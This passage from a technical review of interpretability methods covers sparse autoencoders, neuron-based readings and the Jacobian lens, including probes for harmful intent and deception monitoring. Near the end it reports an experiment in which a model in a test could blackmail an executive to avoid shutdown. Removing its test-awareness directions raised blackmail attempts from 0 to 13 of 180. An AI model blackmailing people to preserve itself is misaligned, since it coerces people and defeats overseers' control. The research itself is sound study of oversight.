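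The earlier example with fear and anger shows the effect of the penalty on active entries. Fear has the direction $a$ = (1, 0), anger has $b$ = (0.6, 0.8), and a third concept, surprise, has $c$ = (0, 1). The angry state (3, 4) equals both $5b$ and $3a + 4c$, so least squares doesn't distinguish between them. The SAE's loss is lower for $5b$, because the penalty is $\lambda$ for anger alone and $2\lambda$ for fear and surprise together. Suppose every text expresses exactly one of these concepts at strength 5, the encoder's weights are the three directions, and every threshold is 4.5.

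| Text | State | Score for fear | Score for anger | Score for surprise | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening | (5, 0) | 5 | 3 | 0 | (5, 0, 0) |
| Angry | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 | 4 | (0, 5, 0) |
| Surprising | (0, 5) | 0 | 4 | 5 | (0, 0, 5) |

The scores are ordinary projections, so a researcher using a coordinate would give the angry text a fear score of 3. The SAE correctly gives it 0 and still reconstructs all three states exactly.

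But this encoder applies fixed weights and thresholds that worked well on the training data, instead of searching for the sparsest code for each new state. An angry text at strength 8 scores 4.8 for fear and 6.4 for surprise, so the anger, fear and surprise features all become active. A frightening text at strength 4 activates no features, although its projection onto the fear direction is 4. TopK, another common SAE design, keeps only the highest scores for each state, so whether a feature is active depends directly on the other features' scores.

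### What the size of a feature activation means

A feature's activation is zero for every score below its threshold, so a zero cannot be used to distinguish mild fear from no fear. Above the threshold, a larger activation means that the decoder adds more of the feature's direction to the reconstructed state. Researchers need to test whether it also indicates more of the concept.

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic's researchers checked whether the texts that activate a feature involve the concept it is named after, and found that strong activations were more specific than weak ones. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed small activations that "don't seem interpretable" among the reasons to doubt that SAEs find a model's true concepts. An active feature is therefore weak evidence of the concept on its own. As with a coordinate, an auditor needs to know how strong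 the activation is compared with the feature's usual range, and how often texts without the concept reach that level.

Activations of different features are not comparable either, because an activation of 50 may be extreme for one feature and ordinary for another. How much of a concept a feature contributes also depends on the angle between their directions, which matters for the word "short" below.

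### Names that come after the direction

Researchers usually name features by having a language model describe the texts that activate each one most. A description can be wrong even when its feature is useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picked out Italian items with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

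A description can also fit the examples but be too broad. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. In a test of the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was less active in all of them than in English, and inactive in French. Someone who trusted the name "mentions of living rooms" would have concluded that the French texts did not mention any.

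Jørgensen and Hansen named features from labelled data instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They named a feature after a tag if the feature was active often enough in posts with that tag and rarely in other posts. They then steered the model with the feature and checked whether the named topic appeared in its writing. This check avoids the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, because it doesn't depend on which texts activate a feature most. But it shows only that the feature can produce the topic. A feature that makes the model write about baseball might still fail to activate on many texts about baseball.

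### Splitting and absorption

A concept with one direction can correspond to several SAE features. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for features that detect a word's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, words beginning with "L" had two features, one for uppercase "L" and one for lowercase "l". This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm if the researcher finds both features. To detect splitting, they trained a probe on the best single feature and then on the best two. A jump in accuracy suggests that the concept has split.

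Absorption is harder to notice. One feature in layer 3 appeared to detect words that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It activated on most such words but did not activate on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a linear probe classified it correctly. A feature specific to the word "short" activated instead.

The penalty on active entries explains why. Suppose 25% of inputs start with "S", 5% are the word "short", and the two properties have perpendicular directions of length 1. The SAE can give each property its own entry, so that "short" activates both, or it can include the "S" direction in the entry for "short" and leave the "S" entry at zero for that word.

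| | Separate entries | Absorbing entries |
|---|---|---|
| Active on another word with "S" | "S" | "S" |
| Active on "short" | "S" and "short" | "short" |
| Average number of active entries | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every state perfectly, but the absorbing one activates fewer features, so it has the lower loss. Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in a toy experiment with these frequencies. When four concepts occurred independently, a small SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the more general concept into the more specific one. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

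As in the angry text, the entry is zero because another entry explains the state. That zero was right because fear was absent, but this one is wrong because the concept is present. The inner product with the "S" direction would be 1 for "short", as for any other word with "S".

Gemma's sparse code still contained the information. The "short" feature's cosine with the probe's "S" direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation on the word "short" was about five times the main feature's typical activation, so it added a similar amount of "S" to the rebuilt state. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. This effect was no longer significant after the researchers took the "S" component out of the feature's direction.

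Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not solve it. Features in the sparser SAEs tended to miss many cases but rarely fire wrongly, while those in the less sparse SAEs tended to miss fewer cases but fire wrongly more often. Smith and colleagues report that a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, made substantial progress on absorption. Still, a "deception" feature may not fire because a narrower feature, perhaps for invented test results, already accounts for the state. An auditor can check for this by taking the inner product of the SAE's reconstruction of the state with a separately learned deception direction.

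### What the dictionary leaves out

The rebuilt state $\hat h$ never exactly matches the original $h$, and a concept that lies in the residual, $h-\hat h$, activates no feature. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, reported that when the best SAEs of the time replaced the original state at a single layer, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting the rise in loss on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes more compute when the loss is already low.

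That estimate concerns the model's general ability, but Smith and colleagues' results suggest that the lost part also contains information about concepts that auditors care about. They trained one probe for harmful intent on the original states and another on the rebuilt ones, and the second was significantly worse on new kinds of prompts. A coordinate doesn't have this problem, because it uses the whole state.

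Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn partly different features if they start from different random values, and Jørgensen and Hansen caution that no dictionary is guaranteed to be exhaustive. For example, suppose a concept's values are spread evenly around a circle. Four directions a quarter-turn apart reconstruct these states equally well after any rotation, so the loss is the same for every such set and different runs can learn different ones. An SAE may therefore lack a feature for fear only because of its random starting values, whereas difference of means always gives the same direction for the same texts.

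Finally, a feature that makes sense to people may not reflect anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had run many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some gave positive results by chance.

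Some of the apparent meaning of SAE features may come from the text rather than from the model's training. An untrained network still gives each word its own vector, so an SAE could learn word features from it. Researchers can check for this by running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model. A feature can also seem to match a concept by chance when a researcher searches a large dictionary. If 16,000 features had random scores on 72 texts with a concept and 72 without, the best of them would still reach an AUROC of about 0.7. Testing the chosen feature on new texts guards against this.

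### Three comparisons on labelled data

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection methods on 500 concepts at each of four locations in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE features, so each already had a feature that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote texts that included each concept. The test also contained hard negatives, which were texts that used a word related to the concept in a different sense. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept.

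| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training labels | 0.917 |
| Classifier using only word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing description | 0.695 |

SAEs detected concepts poorly when Wu and colleagues chose features by their descriptions, but choosing them using labeled examples closed 90% of the gap to difference of means. The dictionary therefore usually contained a good detector, and most of the problem was in the descriptions. They acknowledge that the descriptions lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Word counts did almost as well as the best features, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether any of these methods can detect a concept that has no telltale vocabulary.

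The same benchmark tested steering, where SAEs scored 0.165 out of 2, difference of means scored 0.239 and prompting scored 0.894. Using labels to choose the SAE features did not help; the score was 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen used their own method to choose and name features, and brought SAEs close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615, but not close to prompting. A poor benchmark score for SAE steering may therefore be due as much to the choice of features as to the dictionary.

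Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection with SAEs more fairly by combining features. On each of 113 datasets, they picked the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on up to 128 of them. They expected this to help where ordinary probes do poorly, with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, because a small set of meaningful features might keep a probe from fitting noise.

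To compare SAE probes fairly with other probes, one study considered a researcher who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of data, this researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with classes as unbalanced as 19 to 1. For wrong labels and for changed test data, such as translated text, the study compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probes did worse on average.

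An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such an advantage. When SAE probes and ordinary probes both read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6% of datasets against the same last-token baseline. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens.

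Smith and colleagues compared linear probes with sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features at detecting whether a user intends harm, a concept that matters for safety. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others that included new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

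The team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. Their results are good evidence against using a single feature to monitor for harmful intent, but weaker evidence that the features were wrong. The researchers point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, and that a probe could be combining many smaller ones. If so, the SAE would be working as intended, and the probe's direction, even if it classifies accurately, would not represent the single concept it is named after.

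### Finding concepts that nobody was looking for

In all three comparisons, the researchers had labels for a known concept, which is where an SAE adds least. A concept direction measures only the concept it was trained on, so an SAE's main advantage is for someone who doesn't know what to look for and can use its active features as a list of concepts to check.

In the harmful-intent study, the researchers quickly saw from the features that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the methods, which helped the ordinary probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar difference in a dataset of human and AI writing. A feature that fired mostly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

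They later got the same insight from an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it scored highest. So this advantage is partly convenience, since public tools already describe SAE features. But an SAE can separately show cues that a probe may mix in its single direction.

A feature can also be more accurate than a dataset's labels. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset labelled as grammatical. According to a vote among three language models, 25% of a sample of the dataset's labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature did considerably better than a logistic regression probe, probably because the probe was trained on the incorrect labels, while the SAE learned the feature's direction without labels.

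A long transcript can produce too many suggestions to read. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token turn produces 25,000 activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In June 2026, Anthropic reported on turn-averaged SAEs, which address this by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn before computing the sparse code. The same turn would then produce only about 50 activations.

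In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which a reviewer would want to know. When a language model judged which list of features described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged list 77% of the time. But it could pick out the right turn from ten only 74% of the time using turn-averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary ones, which often named specific words from the turn. Averaging may also obscure brief events, as it did for the probes that missed short attacks inside long prompts. Turn-averaged features therefore seem better suited to summarising a model's general conduct than to catching a single deceptive sentence.

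### Reading neurons directly

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers may not need to train a dictionary because the model already contains one. Each MLP neuron computes a number from the state, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron therefore resembles an SAE feature, except that it is part of the model. Using neurons as the dictionary leaves no reconstruction error, and later layers can use anything a neuron adds.

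Researchers had largely stopped using individual neurons to interpret networks because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cats' faces and car fronts. The leading explanation became superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading. He had helped find the original example, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network reads that combination back out.

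He also retrained the image model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. If a shortage of neurons had caused the confusion, an architectural change should not have removed it. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that expanded from one meaning to related ones, as when a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

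The 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The model depended more on stronger activations, and the researchers could describe them more precisely. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy.

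Other groups reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and was adding "John" in both cases. In their samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

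Neurons and SAE features rank similarly as detectors. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes the claim that neurons are clean. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also left out an expert that is always active. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Needing this many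 neurons is a serious problem for reading a whole state neuron by neuron. It doesn't show that individual neurons have unrelated jobs, but inneratom-ai plans to test that separately.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would hold on stranger texts, such as jailbreaks, nonsense or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. That is a fair request, given how much the apparent meaning of BERT's neurons changed with the dataset. There is also contrary evidence from AlexNet, an early image model, for which *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found principal components more complete and easier to interpret than neurons. Cammarata's account of older architectures might explain that result, but it would need testing on AlexNet itself.

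Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could still exist elsewhere in the model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two ideas by pointing out that neurons can respond to several concepts without any superposition, for example if the model stores concepts along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. The reverse is possible too. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP's 3,072 neurons write into only 768 dimensions. If every neuron stood for exactly one concept, their output vectors still could not all be perpendicular. For $N$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions, the average squared cosine between different vectors is at least

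$$\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}=\frac{3072-768}{768\times3071}\approx0.001$$

which corresponds to a typical cosine of at least 0.03. Even a coordinate along one neuron's output vector would therefore need a baseline.

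## The Jacobian lens: directions defined by their effect on what the model can say

Difference of means, probes and sparse autoencoders derive their directions from the activation vectors that texts produce. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) derives them from how those vectors affect the model's output. It gives each token in the vocabulary a lens vector, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's state most raises, on average, that token's score in the present or later output. A lens vector therefore affects the output by definition, but only as an average over many texts. The model may not use the coordinate at all in a particular text, so the definition alone doesn't settle premise 4.

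### From a small push to a list of words

A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. If a researcher adds a small vector to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final state at a later position $t'$ changes by roughly the Jacobian times that vector. The model then scores each token $w$ by the inner product of the final state with a vector $u_w$, which is one row of the unembedding matrix. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens, over every position $t$ and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

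$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad v_w=J_\ell^{\top}u_w$$

Here $v_w$ is the lens vector for token $w$, and its inner product with a state $h$ gives the token's score, apart from a final rescaling. Sorting the tokens by score gives a list of words. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped the calculation one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the lists noisier.

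Suppose the final layer has $u$ = (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "ant", but a middle layer stores the two concepts the other way round. The Jacobians from that layer in two texts might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.5 is specific to each text and cancels out in the average $J$. The lens vector for "spider" is (0, 1), so a middle-layer state of (0, 3) scores 3 for "spider" and 0 for "ant". The logit lens applies $u$ directly, without the Jacobian, so the same state scores 0 for "spider" and 3 for "ant".

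In a real model, the two lenses agree near the end, where few updates remain, and differ earlier. On one question that required several unspoken steps, the J-lens lists for Sonnet 4.5 went from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" only in later layers, and before that it showed fragments such as "vah". *J-Space* repeated the comparison on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spider" topped the J-lens list at layers 22 to 24 but appeared in the logit lens list only after layer 26.

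Gurnee and colleagues also built six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets, though its advantage was small on two. A tuned lens, which trains a map at each layer to predict the model's output, did worst. On the Mars question, it gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model, in place of the steps leading to that answer. The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the next token and the J-lens was the worst, so a readout can predict the answer well without showing how the model reached it.

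Lens vectors have a close relation to the directions in earlier sections. Let $g(h)$ be the probability that the model says $w$ from state $h$. If the states follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(h)]=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(h)(h-\mu)]$$

The left side is the average effect of a small push, which is roughly what the J-lens computes. The expectation on the right is proportional to the average state when the model outputs $w$ minus the overall average state. A lens vector is therefore roughly a difference of means multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}$. Haufe and colleagues use the same multiplication to turn an encoding direction into a decoding direction. The match is approximate because real activations aren't normally distributed.

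That makes a lens vector suitable for reading states, but researchers also add lens vectors to states. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that, to first order, adding the averaged vector raises the target word's score more than adding any other vector of the same length. This claim depends on how length is measured, and adding the vector can also raise the scores of other words.

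### Three measures of one word

Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of a word a state contains in three ways:

- **Score or rank:** the inner product or cosine of the state with one lens vector, or the word's place in the sorted list.
- **Joint coordinates:** the amounts of two chosen lens vectors that together best fit the state. The researchers exchange these amounts when they swap one concept for another.
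- **Sparse coefficients:** the amounts in the best-fitting combination of at most $k$ lens vectors, with no negative amounts allowed.

These can give completely different results for the same word. For example, if the lens vectors are (1, 0) for "spider", (0.6, 0.8) for "ant" and (0.96, 0.28) for "spiders", and the state contains 5 units of "spiders", then the state is (4.8, 1.4).

| Measure | "spider" | "ant" | "spiders" |
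|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Joint coordinates of "spider" and "ant" | 3.75 | 1.75 | not included |
| Sparse coefficients with $k=1$ | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The state has nothing to do with ants, yet "ant" scores 4.0 because its vector overlaps with the one for "spiders". The joint fit lowers this to 1.75 but can't remove it without a vector for "spiders". The sparse fit correctly gives "ant" a zero, but it also gives "spider" a zero, which is misleading.

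The J-space is the set of states that such a sparse combination can express exactly. The limit on $k$ is essential because a vocabulary has more tokens than the state has dimensions. Without the limit, some combination of lens vectors could reproduce any state.

### Ranks, random directions and crowded lists

Every state has a top-ranked word, even one that represents nothing with a name. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, gives a chance level for the logit lens. With $V$ tokens and $d$ dimensions, a word stands out from random alignment only if its squared cosine with the vector exceeds

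$$f^*=\frac{2\ln(2V)}{d+2\ln(2V)}$$

which is 0.89% for the model Phi-2. When Tuomi applied the logit lens to the difference between "hot dog" and "cold dog" at an early layer, "fried" headed the list with a squared cosine of only 0.6%. Ranking by inner product favours tokens with long vectors, and the J-lens ranks tokens the same way. The opposite error occurred in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best food word at "dog" ranked about 60th, but a trained probe still identified the hot dog as food with near certainty.

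Gurnee and colleagues use cut-offs ranging from the top 1 to the top 25, and some of their experiments count a word that passes at any of many layers or positions, which makes a chance pass more likely. One measure, for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, has an explicit baseline. They averaged the log-probabilities that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. Twelve of 16 evaluations scored higher than real coding sessions, but only ten scored higher than real conversations with Claude. A threshold that ordinary conversations rarely pass would exclude several evaluations, either because the measure missed the model's awareness or because the model represented those evaluations as real use.

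To estimate how many lens vectors are active at once, the researchers added them to the sparse fit one at a time until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. The estimate was close to zero in the first third of the model and then levelled off at a median of about 25. Together, that many lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained. *J-Space* notes that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information.

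Related words tend to become active together, so 25 active vectors are not 25 separate thoughts. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list that began with "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A high score for "whale" may therefore mean only that the text is about the sea. With lists of 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared in the top 25 within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. With unrelated words, only about six were present at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer.

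Mentioning a concept in the prompt can also put it in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on something such as citrus fruits. The concept appeared in the readout on many trials, but it appeared almost as often when they only mentioned it in the prompt, and about as often when they told the model not to think about it. So an auditor learns very little from seeing "deception" rank high after a prompt that mentions deception.

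### Whether a larger coordinate predicts a larger effect

The most direct test of magnitude used 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, such as what the capital of a country is. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens coordinates of one item for those of another, for example France for China. The answer for the new item became the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

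A swap's success depended on how much of the original concept the state contained, measured by the cosine between the state and the concept's lens vector before the swap, averaged over the relevant positions. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, which had the highest cosines, but never worked at normal strength for number words, which had the lowest. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the original answer and ranked the new one lower.

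This is some of the best evidence that the size of a coordinate matters, but part of the relationship comes from the method. A swap moves the state by an amount proportional to the difference between the two coordinates, so when both are small, the swap barely changes the state. In the spider example, exchanging 3.75 and 1.75 moves the state to (4, 3), where "ant" leads "spiders" by only 4.8 to 4.68. At double strength, the state is (3.2, 4.6) and "ant" leads by 5.6 to 4.36. But the joint coordinate of "spider" is then −0.25, which the sparse measure doesn't allow, so the extra successes may partly come from states that don't occur naturally.

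The failure with number words may occur because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them along directions that don't match the vectors for the number tokens. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Larger numbers can appear in the readout. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order through the layers.

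Another experiment tested whether a coordinate reflects how clear the input is. The researchers replaced the vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the state moved steadily from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, most individual states in the middle layers were close to one country or the other. A large coordinate for "France" at that depth therefore doesn't show that the evidence for France was strong. Days of the week behaved somewhat differently in Llama, where an even mixture of two days moved the state towards the centre of the circle.

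### A small part of the vector with most of the effect

If most of the variance lies outside the J-space, a coordinate along an ordinary concept direction mostly measures things the J-lens does not. Gurnee and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting other concept directions into the part that lens vectors can express and the rest.

In one experiment, they averaged the model's state after prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for other concepts to get a vector for the concept. They then had the model think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped its choice for another along each part of the vector. In a second experiment, they learned directions for the unspoken step in 90 two-hop questions, such as "spider" in a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has. A swap succeeded in the naming task if the new item reached the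 top five, and in the two-hop questions if the new answer came first.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Lens-aligned part of the concept direction | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The lens-aligned part held only 6–7% of the variance in the naming experiment and 10–15% in the two-hop experiment. The last row suggests that the rest acted mostly by changing the lens coordinates in later layers.

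The naming experiment compares the parts at equal length, so it shows which has more effect per unit of length. It doesn't show which has more effect in ordinary text, where the lens-aligned part is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. Lens vectors should also do well at changing what the model names, since they are defined by their effect on its output. The two-hop result is more informative because the model never outputs "spider". The lens vector for "spider" could have contained some of the answer, "8", but swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

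This complicates the use of difference of means. Let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the lens-aligned part and the remainder, so that the concept direction is about $0.25p+0.97q$. A state with 4 units of $q$ has a coordinate of 3.9, while a state with 4 units of $p$ has a coordinate of 1.0. The first state's coordinate is almost four times as large, but the second state would change what the model reports far more.

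*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the average favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across texts and positions, and proves that such a direction can explain arbitrarily little or much of the variance in activations.

### Spanish passages and line breaks

The strongest evidence against inferring that a model uses a concept from a lens reading comes from tasks that need the same information for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in an unnamed language and passages whose lines broke at a regular width. They then swapped the language's lens coordinates with those of another language, or replaced the coordinates for line lengths in the forties with those for lengths in the sixties.

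| Information | Task | In the readout? | Did the swap change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Use it to answer another question, such as naming an author | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Continue the passage | Yes | Almost never |
| Language | Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Almost never |
| Line length | Break the next line in the right place | No | No |
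| Line length | State the number of characters | Yes | Yes |
| Line length | Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |

The name of the language appeared in the readout at similar rates in all four language tasks, so nobody could have told from the readout which answers depended on it. However, the researchers made this swap only across the tokens of the question, so the model could still have drawn on the unaltered tokens of the passage when continuing it. The result therefore shows that the model didn't need what the lens read at the question to continue the passage, which is the conclusion an auditor should care about, but it doesn't show that continuing a passage never involves the J-space.

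With line breaks, the model used information that the readout missed. It had to track the length to break the line in the right place, and numbers appeared in the readout once it was asked for the length. The failed swap adds little evidence, because exchanging coordinates close to zero hardly changes the state. The absence of numbers from the lists is stronger evidence that a small lens coordinate, like a large one, doesn't settle whether the model is using a concept.

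In a related experiment, the researchers compared the J-lens with difference-of-means probes after removing the probes' lens-aligned part. They showed the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens readout, while the probe for Python stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" remained far down the lens list. The two readouts can disagree without either being wrong, because the probe registered a property of the text while the lens registered a concept that the model was ready to talk about.

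### What an average effect leaves open

An average can hide large differences between texts. Suppose moving a state along a lens vector raises a word's score by 4 per unit in a quarter of all texts and by 0 in the rest. The average effect is 1 per unit, so the lens assigns a score of 5 to any state with a coordinate of 5, even though that coordinate has no effect on the word's score in three quarters of texts.

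*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the Jacobian's total size comes from relatively few pairs of positions, and argues that the remaining pairs act as noise. It proposes building the lens only from the pairs with the largest Jacobians.

Whether the model uses a coordinate also depends on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 63 descriptions, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and had it name either the country described or a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" from the early J-space layers hardly affected the first task, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country, so the coordinate can help the model suppress a word in those layers. Removing the vector from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

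*MicroLens* (2026) describes an even narrower window in Gemma-3-4B. When the model had to give the antonym of "undue", swapping "undue" for "rural" changed the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. By layer 21, later tokens had already copied the relevant information, so changing the original token had no effect. There was no such window for "comfortable", because the word first reached the top five at layer 23, after the copying was over. An auditor who looked at layer 23 would find a clear reading that no longer affected the answer.

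The most safety-relevant test used the scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The readout contained "leverage" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for words about tests and fiction, the share of transcripts in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is good evidence that those directions affect the model's behavior. But removing the vector for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and what it writes shapes the reasoning that follows. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether blackmail rose because the model stopped silently recognizing the test or because it stopped mentioning the test in its written reasoning.

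### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a token of their own. It gave "black" in the blackmail scenario and "phot" for photosynthesis. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried a template lens, which averages the states just before a given word in many passages, subtracts the average for other words and multiplies by the inverse covariance. On two-hop questions, the template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens did much worse on longer words. However, the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes gave the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

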